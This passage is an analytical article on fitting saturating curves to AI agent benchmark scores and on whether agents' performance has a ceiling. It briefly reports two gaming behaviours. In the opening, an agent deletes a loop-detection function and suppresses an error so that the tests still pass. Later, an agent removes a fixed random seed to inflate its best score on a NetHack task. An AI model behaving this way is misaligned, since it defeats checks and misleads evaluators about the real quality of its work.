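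Some damage doesn't appear in the tests until later. In one milestone of Nushell, a command-line shell, the agent had to make the program report an error when someone uses "break" outside a loop. The original programmers added a check with one narrow exception for a known false alarm. The agent instead deleted the function that detects loops and suppressed the error in every block of code. The tests still passed because another part of the program happened to catch the misplaced "break". Anyone who later needs the deleted function, including the agent, will have to rebuild it.

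#### From accumulating damage to a ceiling

Together these findings are strong evidence that the agents' own damage slows them down, but they don't establish a ceiling, because damage can accumulate without one. An agent could fix all ten new tests at every milestone, break five old tests each time and never repair them, so that every broken test counts against all its later milestones. Its score would be 0.81 on the first milestone, 0.31 on the tenth and 0.04 on the hundredth. Its recall would be perfect, its cumulative precision would flatten and inherited faults would soon dominate, as in the experiment. Yet its marginal score would fall in proportion to 1/n, like Agent B's in the previous section, so its total score would grow without limit.

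A real ceiling requires each fault to make the next one more likely or harder to repair. The tests that don't run are the best evidence that this happens. When a fault stops part of a project from compiling, the agent can lose the points for a whole group of tests, and it also loses the feedback it needs to find its other mistakes. In the error chains that began with logic errors, tests that did not run made up 17% of all events, and inherited failures made up 12%. An agent that could no longer get its project to compile would earn nothing on any later milestone, so its cumulative score would stop rising.

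## When the data do not determine the ceiling

Even if an agent does stall, its scores may not be enough to estimate the ceiling. If a run ends while the curve is still rising, the scores may contain little information about where it will level off, and curves with very different ceilings can fit them about equally well.

### What early scores determine

Expanding the exponential curve y = a(1 − e^(−bx)) as a series gives

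y = abx − ab²x²/2 + ab³x³/6 − …

While bx is small, the first term is much larger than the rest, so the curve is almost the straight line y = abx. Early scores therefore determine the product ab, which is the agent's starting rate, but not a or b separately. Scores here are in percentage points of everything available in one window. An agent with a ceiling of 45% and b = 1.64 starts at a rate of 74 points per window, and so does an agent with a ceiling of 90% and b = 0.82. After 6% of the window they have 4.2 and 4.3 points, and by the end they have 36 and 50.

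The ceiling estimate depends on the bend, which is how far the score has fallen below the straight line. This shortfall is roughly bx/2 as a fraction. An agent with a retain value of 0.8 ends the window only about 10% below the line, and its fitted ceiling is about five times its final score. If the true shortfall were 8% instead, the ceiling would be more than six times the final score. Ceilings are therefore least certain for agents that slow down gradually.

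The curve reconstructed earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 is in a better position, because at 36.3% it has already covered 81% of the way to its 45% ceiling. A short formula shows how firmly the scores then fix the ceiling. Suppose the agent earns d₁ points in the first half of the window and d₂ in the second. On an exponential curve, earnings shrink by the same factor, d₂/d₁, in every further half-window. Adding up the geometric series gives

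a = d₁²/(d₁ − d₂)

Here d₁ is 25.2 and d₂ is 11.1, which gives an estimated ceiling of 45. With the same final score, the estimate would be 53 if the halfway score were two points lower and 41 if it were two points higher. If single milestone scores scatter by about 30 points around their expected values, chance typically moves the halfway total of a 98-milestone benchmark by about 2 points.

All of this takes for granted that the exponential is the right curve, which is the larger uncertainty.

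### Four curves through the same window

The next example is an illustration and not a fit to the benchmark's data. It starts from the same reconstructed exponential and adds three rivals that match it at the middle and the end of the window:

- exponential: y = 45(1 − e^(−1.64x))
- hyperbola: y = 64.8x/(0.785 + x)
- shifted logarithm: y = 20.86 ln(1 + 4.7x)
- power law: y = 36.3x^0.526

| Windows completed | Exponential | Hyperbola | Shifted logarithm | Power law |
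|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15.2% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| 0.5 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 0.75 | 31.9% | 31.7% | 31.5% | 31.2% |
| 1 | 36.3% | 36.3% | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 46.5% | 48.8% | 52.3% |
| 4 | 44.9% | 54.2% | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Ceiling | 45% | 65% | none | none |

Within the window, the exponential and the hyperbola always differ by less than 0.6 points, yet their ceilings are 20 points apart. The agent never reaches 50% under the exponential, but it does after about 2.7 windows under the hyperbola, 2.1 under the shifted logarithm and 1.8 under the power law.

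The power law is the easiest of the four curves to reject. It is up to 4 points above the exponential early on, and in a project with 14 milestones, the benchmark's average, it implies that the agent would earn more than full marks on the first one. Rejecting it does not establish a ceiling, though, because the shifted logarithm also has no ceiling and fits more closely. It starts less steeply than the power law and stays within 1.3 points of the exponential for the whole window.

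In a project of 14 milestones, the exponential implies a score of about 70% on the first milestone, the hyperbola 76% and the shifted logarithm 85%. The strongest agents scored above 80% in independent evaluation, which closely resembles a first milestone, so the start of the run doesn't favor the exponential. At the end of the window, the three curves are rising by 14, 16 and 17 points per window, and it would take far more than 98 noisy milestones to tell those rates apart.

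### When the best-fitting ceiling is infinite

Software testers found a clear case of this problem decades ago in the Goel-Okumoto model (1979), their version of the exponential curve. In this model, a is the expected total number of faults, and testers discover them at an expected rate of ab·e^(−bt) at time t. They usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed discoveries most probable.

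Suppose testers find n faults, at times t₁ to tₙ, in a test of length T. The logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

ln L = n ln a + n ln b − b(t₁ + … + tₙ) − a(1 − e^(−bT))

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = n/(1 − e^(−bT))

so the fitted curve passes exactly through the final total. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero, and substituting this value of a, gives a condition on the mean discovery time t̄:

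t̄ = 1/b − T/(e^(bT) − 1)

The right-hand side is the model's mean discovery time within the window. If b is very large, discoveries cluster at the start and the mean is close to zero. As b shrinks towards zero, discoveries spread out evenly and the mean rises towards T/2 without reaching it. A positive b therefore solves the equation only if t̄ is less than T/2. If the average discovery comes at or after the middle of the test, the likelihood keeps increasing as b approaches zero and a grows without limit, so the best fit is a straight line and the estimated ceiling is infinite.

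*Estimating the parameters of a non-homogeneous Poisson-process model for software reliability* (Hossain and Dahiya, 1993) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for the estimates to be finite, positive and unique. *Selected Stochastic Models in Reliability* (Jokiel-Rokita and Magiera, 2011) gives the half-window rule as a special case of a 1996 theorem by Zhao and Xie. The rule also has a version for grouped data, where the exact event times are unknown. *Parameter Estimation Based on Grouped or Continuous Data for Truncated Exponential Distributions* places each event at the midpoint of its interval and shows that a solution exists if the average midpoint falls in the first half of the window. Milestone scores are grouped data, since each one covers the points from a stretch of work.

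The estimate becomes unstable well before it becomes infinite. If testers find 20 faults in ten weeks, with a mean discovery time of 4 weeks, the estimated total is 28 faults. With the same 20 faults and a mean of 4.8 weeks, the estimate is 94, and at 5 weeks there is no finite estimate. A difference of 0.8 weeks in the mean therefore more than triples the estimated ceiling.

Jokiel-Rokita and Magiera measured how often the method fails by simulating 2,000 test histories for each of several settings. In the setting below, the true expected total was 1,000 faults and b was 0.2.

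| Length of test | Faults found, on average | Histories with no estimate | Average of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 45% | 496 |
| 1 | 181 | 34% | 785 |
| 2 | 329 | 14% | 998 |
| 5 | 631 | 0% | 1,014 |

Nearly half of the shortest tests gave no ceiling, even though each produced about 95 faults. The other short tests gave ceilings that averaged about half the true value. This happens because a test yields a low estimate when its faults happen to come early and no estimate when they come late. A researcher who drops the failed fits and reports the rest will publish ceilings that are too low.

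Longer tests fix the failures but don't make the estimate exact. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (Jeske and Pham, 2001) proved that the estimates do not converge on the true values even if testing continues forever, because one program has a limited number of faults and that number is partly random. In another of the simulated settings, with 100 expected faults, the typical error of the estimate was 9.9 after a short test that found nearly all of them and 9.7 after a test 20 times as long. Repeating the test on other programs would have helped more. By the same reasoning, once an agent's curve has flattened, several runs on several projects improve the estimate of the ceiling more than one very long run.

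The half-window rule is still a useful check for benchmark scores, although the exact probabilities don't apply because scores are not counts of faults. On the reconstructed curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the average point arrives 37% of the way through the window, so an exponential fit gives a finite ceiling.

However, every curve that slows down throughout the window passes this check, including curves that have no ceiling. A score that grows as the square root of x has no limit, but its average point arrives a third of the way through the window. Fitting the exponential to it with the likelihood equations above would produce a ceiling 13% above the latest score, however long the window is. A finite fitted ceiling therefore shows only that the agent has slowed down, which is already visible in the graph.

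A more flexible formula can even produce a ceiling before the data show any slowdown. In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) fitted a curve to the first 14 days of IBM Entry, a 21-day record of software failures. Thirty failures had occurred by then. The fitted curve was still getting steeper on day 14 and starts to level off half a day later, after the fitted data end, yet its formula has a limit of about 99 failures. The curve's forecast of 19 failures for the final week was reasonably close to the 16 observed, but that does not test the limit of 99. Huynh argues that the shape of a fitted curve and the shape of the underlying process need separate evidence.

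### A close fit to running totals is weak evidence

Researchers often report how well a curve fits as R², the share of the variation among the data points that the curve accounts for. R² is nearly always high for cumulative scores because each total includes all the earlier scores, so the totals rise smoothly even if the individual scores vary widely.

If an agent earns 0.6 on every odd-numbered milestone and nothing on every even-numbered one, a straight line fitted to its running total over ten milestones explains 97% of the variation, while a straight line fitted to the ten separate scores explains only 3%. The first figure is high mainly because the total grows from 0.6 to 3.0, and any rising line can account for much of that growth.

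Researchers can't use a high R² to tell the rival curves apart either. Within the window, the 65% hyperbola accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation in the 45% exponential. If the agent followed one curve and they fitted the other, they would see an almost perfect match.

The errors in running totals are also correlated, which makes standard confidence intervals too narrow. Huynh notes that "cumulative observations are not independent samples" and instead fits the number of new failures in each interval.

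The same approach works for milestones. If the total follows the exponential curve and x counts milestones, the expected score on milestone n is

sₙ = a(e^(−b(n−1)) − e^(−bn))

A researcher can fit a and b to these separate scores. The fit will look much worse and the interval for a will be wider, but the interval will be closer to what the data can support. It is still imperfect because an unrepaired fault can lower several milestone scores in a row, which makes neighboring errors correlated. Resampling whole projects instead of single milestones would account for that correlation, although seven projects are few for the purpose.

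### Averaging projects that stall at different rates

A curve for a whole benchmark also combines results from several projects, and the average of several exponential curves is not exponential unless they all level off at the same rate. Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 50% on each of two projects, but levels off quickly on one (b = 4) and slowly on the other (b = 0.5).

| | Halfway | End of window | Ceiling |
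|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-stalling project | 43.2% | 49.1% | 50% |
| Slow-stalling project | 11.1% | 19.7% | 50% |
| Average of the two | 27.1% | 34.4% | 50% |
| Exponential through the average | 27.1% | 34.4% | 37% |

The exponential through the averages has a ceiling of 37%, which is 13 points too low for both projects. Early in the window, the average slows down mainly because the first project is approaching its ceiling. Later, nearly all the growth comes from the second project, which levels off more slowly. A single exponential continues the early slowdown at the same pace, so it flattens too soon. Whenever the individual curves are exponentials with different rates, an exponential drawn through the start, middle and end of their average has a ceiling that is too low.

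If many projects each follow an exponential curve with the same ceiling a, and their rates are exponentially distributed with mean 1/k, their average curve is exactly the hyperbola ax/(k + x). The hyperbola in the earlier example could therefore be the average of projects that each follow an exponential with a ceiling of 65%. An analyst who fitted one exponential to that average would report a ceiling of 45%.

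The projects in SWE-Milestone differ enough for this to matter. If one window means one whole project, a project's length alone changes b. An agent whose expected score falls by 10% at each milestone has a retain value of 0.39 over the shortest project's 9 milestones and 0.09 over the longest one's 23. The size of the bias in the 45% figure is unknown, since it depends on how the rates vary and on how the researchers combined the projects. Fitting each project separately and then averaging the ceilings would avoid the bias, but each curve would be fitted to very few scores, and the average would have no ceiling if the agent had none on even one project.

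### Refitting on a growing window

The repeated refitting by Deng and colleagues is a better check than a single fit, because a wrong formula tends to produce a ceiling that drifts. The table shows how the ceiling from an exponential fit changes when the agent follows one of the curves from the earlier example. Each entry comes from applying the formula d₁²/(d₁ − d₂) to the two halves of the available data.

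| Data used for the fit | True curve exponential | True curve hyperbola | True curve shifted logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a window | 45% | 40% | 36% |
| One window | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Two windows | 45% | 51% | 55% |
| Four windows | 45% | 56% | 67% |

If the exponential is right, the estimate changes across refits only because of noise. If the agent's performance follows the hyperbola, the estimate rises slowly towards 65%, and if it follows the shifted logarithm, the estimate keeps rising indefinitely. A steady rise across refits is good evidence that the last estimate is still too low.

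A stable estimate is harder to interpret. With only one window of data, one can compare the first two rows, where the exponential and the hyperbola differ by 5 points. A 2-point error in a single score can produce a shift that large. The successive fits also share most of their data, so agreement among the last five is not five independent confirmations. A stable series does count against curves that slow down much less than the exponential within the window, such as the power law.

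Forecasting held-out scores is a stronger test, provided that those scores are not used to choose the curve. The test is more powerful when the forecast reaches further ahead. The exponential and the hyperbola are only 3 points apart after a second window but 9 points apart after a fourth, so a successful forecast one window ahead may not rule out either curve. EdgeBench compares several curves on longer runs in a similar way.

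### Ceilings in the training of models

Researchers who study how AI models improve during training face the same difficulty, even though their runs have many more data points than agent benchmarks do and, unlike those benchmarks, sometimes get close to their limit.

Huang and colleagues trained models to search many steps ahead in a proof and compared a Weibull curve with a power law on four of them. Training proceeded in stages. When a model answered 98% of the current proofs correctly, it moved on to proofs that need one more step of search. The researchers fitted both curves to the first 70% of the stages each model completed, then predicted the rest. The table shows the typical error on those later stages, in steps.

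| Model | Steps reached | Fitted ceiling (95% interval) | Error, Weibull | Error, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 46 | 51 (49–57) | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75 | 82 (78–83) | 0.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 244 | 324 (304–404) | 17.1 | 23.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 133 | 235 (175–315) | 3.7 | 9.3 |

The Weibull curve did best in every comparison, most clearly for the two models that had reached about 90% of their fitted ceilings. Pythia-2.8B had reached only 57%, and its interval is 140 steps wide. Huang and colleagues warn that the upper ends of the intervals for Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-0.6B rise substantially when they change a setting in the calculation.

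They also compared the curves by AICc, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The Weibull curve scored better for all four models, by margins of 57 to 493. The researchers treat these margins only as a ranking because AICc assumes independent errors, and theirs were strongly autocorrelated (each error resembled the one before it). The Weibull curve can also imitate a power law if its scale is large enough, so it was unlikely to fit worse on the data used to choose its parameters.

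Their most informative test modeled increments, the number of rounds of training each new stage required, instead of the total number of steps reached. For Qwen3-0.6B, this changed the correlation between neighboring errors from 0.95 to −0.14. The Weibull curve still predicted the later stages significantly better for three of the models, although for Pythia-1.4B the result held for only one of the ways they split the data. For Pythia-2.8B, the Weibull curve fitted to the totals had a ceiling of 235 steps, but the one fitted to the increments had no identifiable limit and made the same predictions as the power law.

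Khatri and colleagues (2025) did similar work on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for successful attempts. They used a curve with a ceiling to extrapolate a training run's final performance from its earlier part. Their formula adds a starting score above zero to the log-sigmoid. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to apply this formula to language models they had trained to solve chess puzzles, but in most cases they could not.

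Shen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on models of four main sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Only the smallest models trained long enough, relative to their size, for their performance to begin levelling off. The researchers estimated ceilings for ten runs of these models, ranging from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved. They did not estimate ceilings for the larger models, judging that a reliable estimate would take roughly ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute per run.

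For the larger models they used a first-order expansion of the formula, much as abx is the first-order expansion of the exponential. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale of computing power:

R(C) = R_ref + B(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

C is the computing power used for reinforcement learning, R_ref is the performance at a chosen reference amount C_ref, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. The formula has no ceiling, but it describes only the range the researchers observed, and they caution against reading it as a sign of unlimited improvement.

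It also forecasts well within that range. Shen and colleagues left out each of 36 runs in turn, fitted the other 35, and predicted the missing run from its model's size and amount of earlier training. The typical error was about 2 percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest model and predicted those from the smaller ones, the error rose to almost 5 points.

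## EdgeBench: forecasting longer runs on the same task

EdgeBench measures how much an agent gains from more time on the same task, whereas the SWE-Milestone curve counts milestones. An agent's best score so far must level off eventually, and the question is whether scores from the early hours are enough to predict the score at which it will.

### The tasks and the runs

The benchmark has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in combinatorial optimization (such as routing delivery vehicles), 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics, and 8 games. Human experts' recorded effort averages 57 hours per task, with a maximum of 320. ByteDance Seed looked for tasks on which no current agent can get full marks, so when an average curve flattens, it is not because agents have reached the maximum score.

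The study, published in July 2026, covers five models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model worked on each task three times for 12 hours, which gives 402 curves per model. Including longer runs and side experiments, the runs total about 38,000 hours. The harness resumes a run after a crash and discourages agents from stopping early, so most agents use the full time available.

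### A smooth average of jagged runs

Single runs are far from smooth. In one run on the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 scored 42.8 out of 100 with its first valid submission and had reached only 52.3 by the fourth hour. It then found that its model of the two merging black holes was badly calibrated. Its score on the part of the task covering their speed and separation, which carries 30% of the marks, rose from 64 to 89 within an hour, adding 7.4 points to the total. The agent finished the run at 67.0. Of its 224 submissions, 27 raised the best score by at least 0.1 points. A saturating curve fitted to the first four hours would probably have levelled off in the low fifties.

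The researchers average the curves over all tasks, and the jumps largely cancel out.

| Time | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 23.3 | 26.0 | 29.7 | 36.8 | 39.0 |
| 4 hours | 27.1 | 30.4 | 34.0 | 42.1 | 45.7 |
| 6 hours | 29.0 | 32.9 | 36.5 | 44.5 | 48.1 |
| 8 hours | 29.9 | 34.9 | 38.0 | 46.3 | 49.8 |
| 10 hours | 30.9 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
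| 12 hours | 31.0 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 51.3 |

They then fit the log-sigmoid, the S-shaped curve in logarithmic time, to each model's average. R² is at least 0.997 for all five models. The same formula also fits each of the six task families, though the averages over small families are noisier. The fitting error falls steadily as the researchers average over more tasks, from one task up to all 134. The pattern therefore describes averages over many tasks, and can't be used to predict when a single unfinished project will stall.

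As the previous section explained, R² values this high provide little evidence about a ceiling. A logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, accounts for 99.9% of the variation in GLM-5.1's six scores in the table.

The researchers also ran four models for 28 hours on 80 of the tasks, and two models for 72 hours on 18 of them. The log-sigmoid again fitted closely, with R² of at least 0.993, which is useful evidence that the formula can describe a run six times as long as the main ones. However, the researchers fitted it to the full 28 or 72 hours, so these results don't show whether the first 12 hours would have predicted performance at hour 72.

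### The forecast from 6.5 to 12 hours

To test a real forecast, the researchers fitted the log-sigmoid to the first 6.5 hours of each average curve and compared its predictions with the rest of the 12-hour curve. The typical error was below one point for every model.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because the forecast less than doubles the length of the window and the scores had only a little further to rise. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 3.2 points between hour 6 and hour 12. A prediction of no progress after hour 6 would have been wrong by less than three points on average.

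A better baseline is a logarithmic curve drawn through only the scores at 4 and 6 hours. It assumes that each doubling of time adds the same number of points indefinitely. The next table applies both baselines to the published averages. It shows root-mean-square errors over the scores at 8, 10 and 12 hours, which are not exactly the times ByteDance Seed used.

| Model | Actual score at 12 hours | Logarithmic forecast for 12 hours | Error, logarithmic curve | Error, no further progress |
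|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 0.14 | 3.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.3 | 40.8 | 0.97 | 2.30 |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 0.32 | 3.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0 | 32.2 | 0.82 | 1.68 |

The logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, also has an error below one point for every model. An accurate forecast over these hours is therefore at most weak evidence for a ceiling.

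The logarithmic forecast for hour 12 is too high for four of the five models, so most agents slowed down somewhat more than it allows. For GPT-5.4, part of the reason may be service failures. *EdgeBench* reports that the service behind this model failed more often than GPT-5.5's did, especially after the sixth hour, and offers this as an explanation for the model's departure from its own log-sigmoid forecast. The paper leaves such failures in the results because anyone who deploys an agent for a day will meet them too. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but it means that a ceiling fitted to such a curve partly reflects how reliable a company's servers were in the spring or summer of 2026.

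### Four bounded curves and one unbounded curve

The researchers compared the log-sigmoid with three other S-shaped curves and with the logarithmic curve, which they call log-linear. They fitted each curve to the full 12-hour, 28-hour and 72-hour windows and pooled the errors.

| Curve | Ceiling | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | yes | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | yes | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | yes | 0.402 |
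| Weibull | yes | 0.404 |
| Log-linear | no | 0.717 |

The log-linear curve does clearly worse, which is the study's best statistical evidence that scores level off. But the comparison includes only one unbounded curve, and that curve is at a disadvantage. It has two adjustable parameters while the others have three, and it falls towards minus infinity at the start of a run, where real scores are near zero, so some of its error could come from the first minutes. An unbounded curve with a third parameter, such as the shifted logarithm from the previous section, would have made the comparison fairer.

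The four bounded curves are within 0.014 points of each other on a scale of 100. The researchers acknowledge that the data can't distinguish them and call their choice of the log-sigmoid "a mechanistic preference, not an empirical exclusion". They propose testing this choice by finding where scores climb fastest on a logarithmic time axis. The log-sigmoid and the log-probit climb fastest at half the ceiling, the log-Gompertz at about 37% of it and the Weibull at about 63%. But the agents pass these levels early. A log-sigmoid drawn through Claude Opus 4.8's scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours puts the halfway point at about 50 minutes. Even a precise measurement there would leave the far end of the curve uncertain.

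The choice of curve matters more for some models than for others. Through those three Claude Opus 4.8 scores, the log-sigmoid has a ceiling of 54 and a Weibull curve has a ceiling of 52. A logarithmic curve through the first and last scores misses the middle one by 1.3 points, so the slowdown is visible for this model.

GLM-5.1 is a very different case. The next table shows three curves that match its scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours to within 0.1 points.

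| Curve through GLM-5.1's scores | Ceiling | 12 hours | 72 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 51 | 37.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| Log-sigmoid | 66 | 37.5 | 48.0 | 58.4 |
| Logarithmic | none | 37.5 | 49.0 | 65.9 |

All three curves forecast 37.5 for the twelfth hour, when the actual average was 37.4. After 72 hours they would still be only about two points apart. The agent would have to work for weeks before its scores gave much evidence of which ceiling is right, if any. This calculation is rough because it uses only three rounded scores. ByteDance Seed also used the first two hours of the run, which would narrow the choice a little. The log-sigmoid gives GLM-5.1 a higher ceiling than Claude Opus 4.8, although GLM-5.1 was 14 points behind after 12 hours. This is probably because the scores don't determine GLM-5.1's ceiling well.

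### The theory behind the log-sigmoid

Since the fit can't settle the matter, the researchers rely on a theory of how agents make progress.

EdgeBench models a task's score as many small units, such as tests to pass or lemmas to prove. Unlocked units make others easier to unlock. For example, the agent can debug a program once it runs, and a proved lemma makes later proofs shorter. EdgeBench assumes that the chance of unlocking a given unit is proportional to the total help it gets from units already unlocked.

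Let x be the share of the reachable score that the agent has unlocked. New points come from help that passes from the unlocked share, x, to the locked share, 1 − x. If that help is spread evenly enough, the rate of progress is proportional to the product of the two:

dx/du = βx(1 − x)

Here u measures how far into the task's difficulty the agent's search has gone, and β is the speed. The product x(1 − x) is 0.09 when x is 0.1, 0.25 when x is 0.5, and 0.09 again when x is 0.9. Progress is therefore slow early in the run, when the agent has little to build on, and late in the run, when little is left to unlock.

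The remaining step connects u with hours. The researchers assume that every further level of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching. Suppose each level takes twice as long as the one before and the first takes an hour. An agent that searches at a steady pace then finishes the levels after 1, 3, 7 and 15 hours. Each new level roughly doubles the total time, so the level reached grows like the logarithm of time, and u can be replaced by ln t:

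dx/d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

The solution is

ln(x/(1 − x)) = β ln(t/t_mid)

where t_mid is the time at which x is one half. Solving for x gives

x = 1/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

and multiplying by S_max turns this into the fitted curve.

This account is more detailed than the one behind the exponential curve, and parts of it are plausible. In the gravitational-wave run, one success does seem to make the next one possible. But x is a share of the *reachable* score, so the theory assumes a ceiling from the start, just as the exponential does. It explains how an agent would approach a fixed limit, but not whether the limit is fixed.

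### What the theory needs

*EdgeBench* is unusually frank about the conditions behind the result and about what happens when they fail.

| Condition | What happens to the curve if it fails |
|---|---|
| Help is spread evenly between the solved and unsolved parts of a task | Bottlenecks cause late starts, long plateaus or several separate climbs |
| No single unit carries much of the score | Visible jumps remain, even in the average |
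| Tasks reach their halfway points at about the same time | The average may still be S-shaped, but the fitted midpoint and slope depend on the length of the window |
| Tasks progress at similar speeds | Fast tasks dominate the early hours and slow ones the later hours, so β reflects the mix of tasks |
| The reachable score stays fixed | The ceiling itself moves during a longer run |
| Each level of difficulty multiplies the search | Logarithmic time is the wrong scale, for example where new data arrive once a day |

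The condition about halfway points looks doubtful for this benchmark. According to EdgeBench's project page, some agents improve quickly and then plateau, while others stay flat until a late breakthrough. Averaging smooths these curves, but their halfway points still fall at different times.

If the agent takes much longer to get halfway to the ceiling on some tasks than on others, the ceiling fitted to their average score can be much too low. For example, two imaginary tasks might both have a ceiling of 60 and a β of 1.5, with the agent getting halfway after one hour on the first and 100 hours on the second. Their average score is 22.2 points at 2 hours, 26.9 at 4 and 29.4 at 8. The log-sigmoid through those three averages levels off at 31 instead of the true 60, because the second task contributes almost nothing in the first eight hours.

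The condition that the reachable score is fixed matters most for forecasting longer runs. The researchers write that S_max describes what is attainable in the range they fitted and is "not necessarily" an absolute upper bound. If a longer run makes some previously useless approach workable, the reachable score rises and the old ceiling no longer applies. The fitted ceiling is therefore a useful summary of where the current kind of progress is heading, but a 12-hour fit can't rule out a different kind of progress on the third day.

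### Learning or repeated luck

To distinguish learning from the luck of repeated attempts, the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each with a total of 12 hours per task. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files, notes and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from scratch each time, and the researchers kept only the best result.

After 12 hours, the continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts averaged 36.1. To limit the effect of chance, the researchers averaged three continuous runs per task and, for the restarts, calculated the expected best score over every possible selection of attempts. The order of the attempts therefore didn't affect the restart score.

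A gap of 6.9 points is good evidence that independent luck isn't the whole explanation, but learning may not account for all of it either. An agent that restarts has to read the task and build a first working version six times, while the continuous agent does so once. Luck can also raise the best score within a continuous run. While developing a task based on the dungeon game NetHack, the researchers saw an agent submit 311 times and reach a best score of 1,501, although its average was 484. The agent had removed a fixed random seed so that its scores would vary more, giving it a better chance of a very high one. The researchers tightened the tasks in response to such cases, for example by testing on hidden sets of random seeds, but no best-so-far score is completely free of luck.

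The researchers also use the result to argue for the log-sigmoid over the Weibull curve, which they associate with independent attempts. This argument is weaker, because an agent that keeps its work will usually beat one that discards it every two hours, whether its progress follows x(1 − x) or some other rule.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of seven models on 36 long research and development tasks, found that reusing experience sometimes improved an agent's later decisions and sometimes misled the agent, and that results varied substantially between runs. The advantage of continuous work on a particular job may therefore differ considerably from the average.

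### Scores that were still rising

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured scores against tokens instead of hours in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and an agent uses more of them on a longer run. The researchers raised the usual token limits on seven benchmarks, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. They let agents summarize old work when their context filled up and submit as many as 999 answers. On most of the benchmarks, a task counted as solved once any answer was correct, so those curves can't fall either.

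The table shows the average gain on the five benchmarks of the main experiment, which covered six models.

| Benchmark | Increase in token limit | Average gain | Models still improving at the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | some |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | some |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | all |
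| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | some |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | none |

A model counts as still improving if its gain over the last doubling of tokens works out to at least one point per tenfold increase. By this measure, no model had levelled off on TerminalBench. The gain of 1.3 points there came from only 37% more tokens, a rate of about nine points per tenfold increase. All ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking exercises were also still improving at 50 million tokens.

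Scores must have a ceiling, since no one can solve more than 100% of the tasks, but these results show how misleading a short window can be. An evaluator who stopped at the customary million tokens on FrontierMath would have missed almost 12 points, although that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that an apparent plateau may come from the test's limit on turns or time. In their HealthBench runs, more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference, which suggests that some plateaus are real, at least for the way they ran their agents.

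Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, study why overall success rates on agent tasks often rise in a straight line against the logarithm of tokens. They find that performance is easier to understand task by task, where the curves are roughly S-shaped. The two patterns are compatible if the curves' halfway points are widely spread across tasks. For example, if an agent solves one task after 1 hour, another after 2, another after 4, and so on up to a tenth after 512, each doubling of time adds one solved task. The total then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of time, without slowing on that scale until the tasks run out. The theory behind EdgeBench has to exclude this case, and does so by assuming that the halfway points are aligned. Whether an average shows a ceiling can therefore depend on which tasks the benchmark includes.

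There is also evidence on the other side. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents on improving other language models through further training. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the agent made about 90% of its improvement in the first half of its token budget, and the last 11 million or so tokens added only 2.1 points. The paper concludes that extra computing has "a clear ceiling" once a task needs a strategy the agent didn't start with, because the agent keeps refining its existing approach. That explanation is plausible, but the 90% figure doesn't establish it. A score that grows with the logarithm of tokens has no ceiling, yet it also makes 90% of its gain in the first half of the budget if the gain is measured from the point where a thousandth of the budget has been used.

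It is also unclear how far these windows are from the run lengths that matter in practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a run on its MirrorCode benchmark, in which agents do large software jobs without access to source code. The run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help, more than six times as long as the longest EdgeBench window.

Extending a curve that far is also difficult because an agent that expects to work for a week may choose a different strategy from one that expects to work for a day. It might spend the first day building tools and testing ideas, so it would score worse that day. Scores from 12-hour runs would then be a poor guide to the same agent's longer runs, however well the curve fitted. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, makes this point in a review of ways to score them, and says that nobody yet knows how large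 the effect is.

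## When the ceiling itself moves

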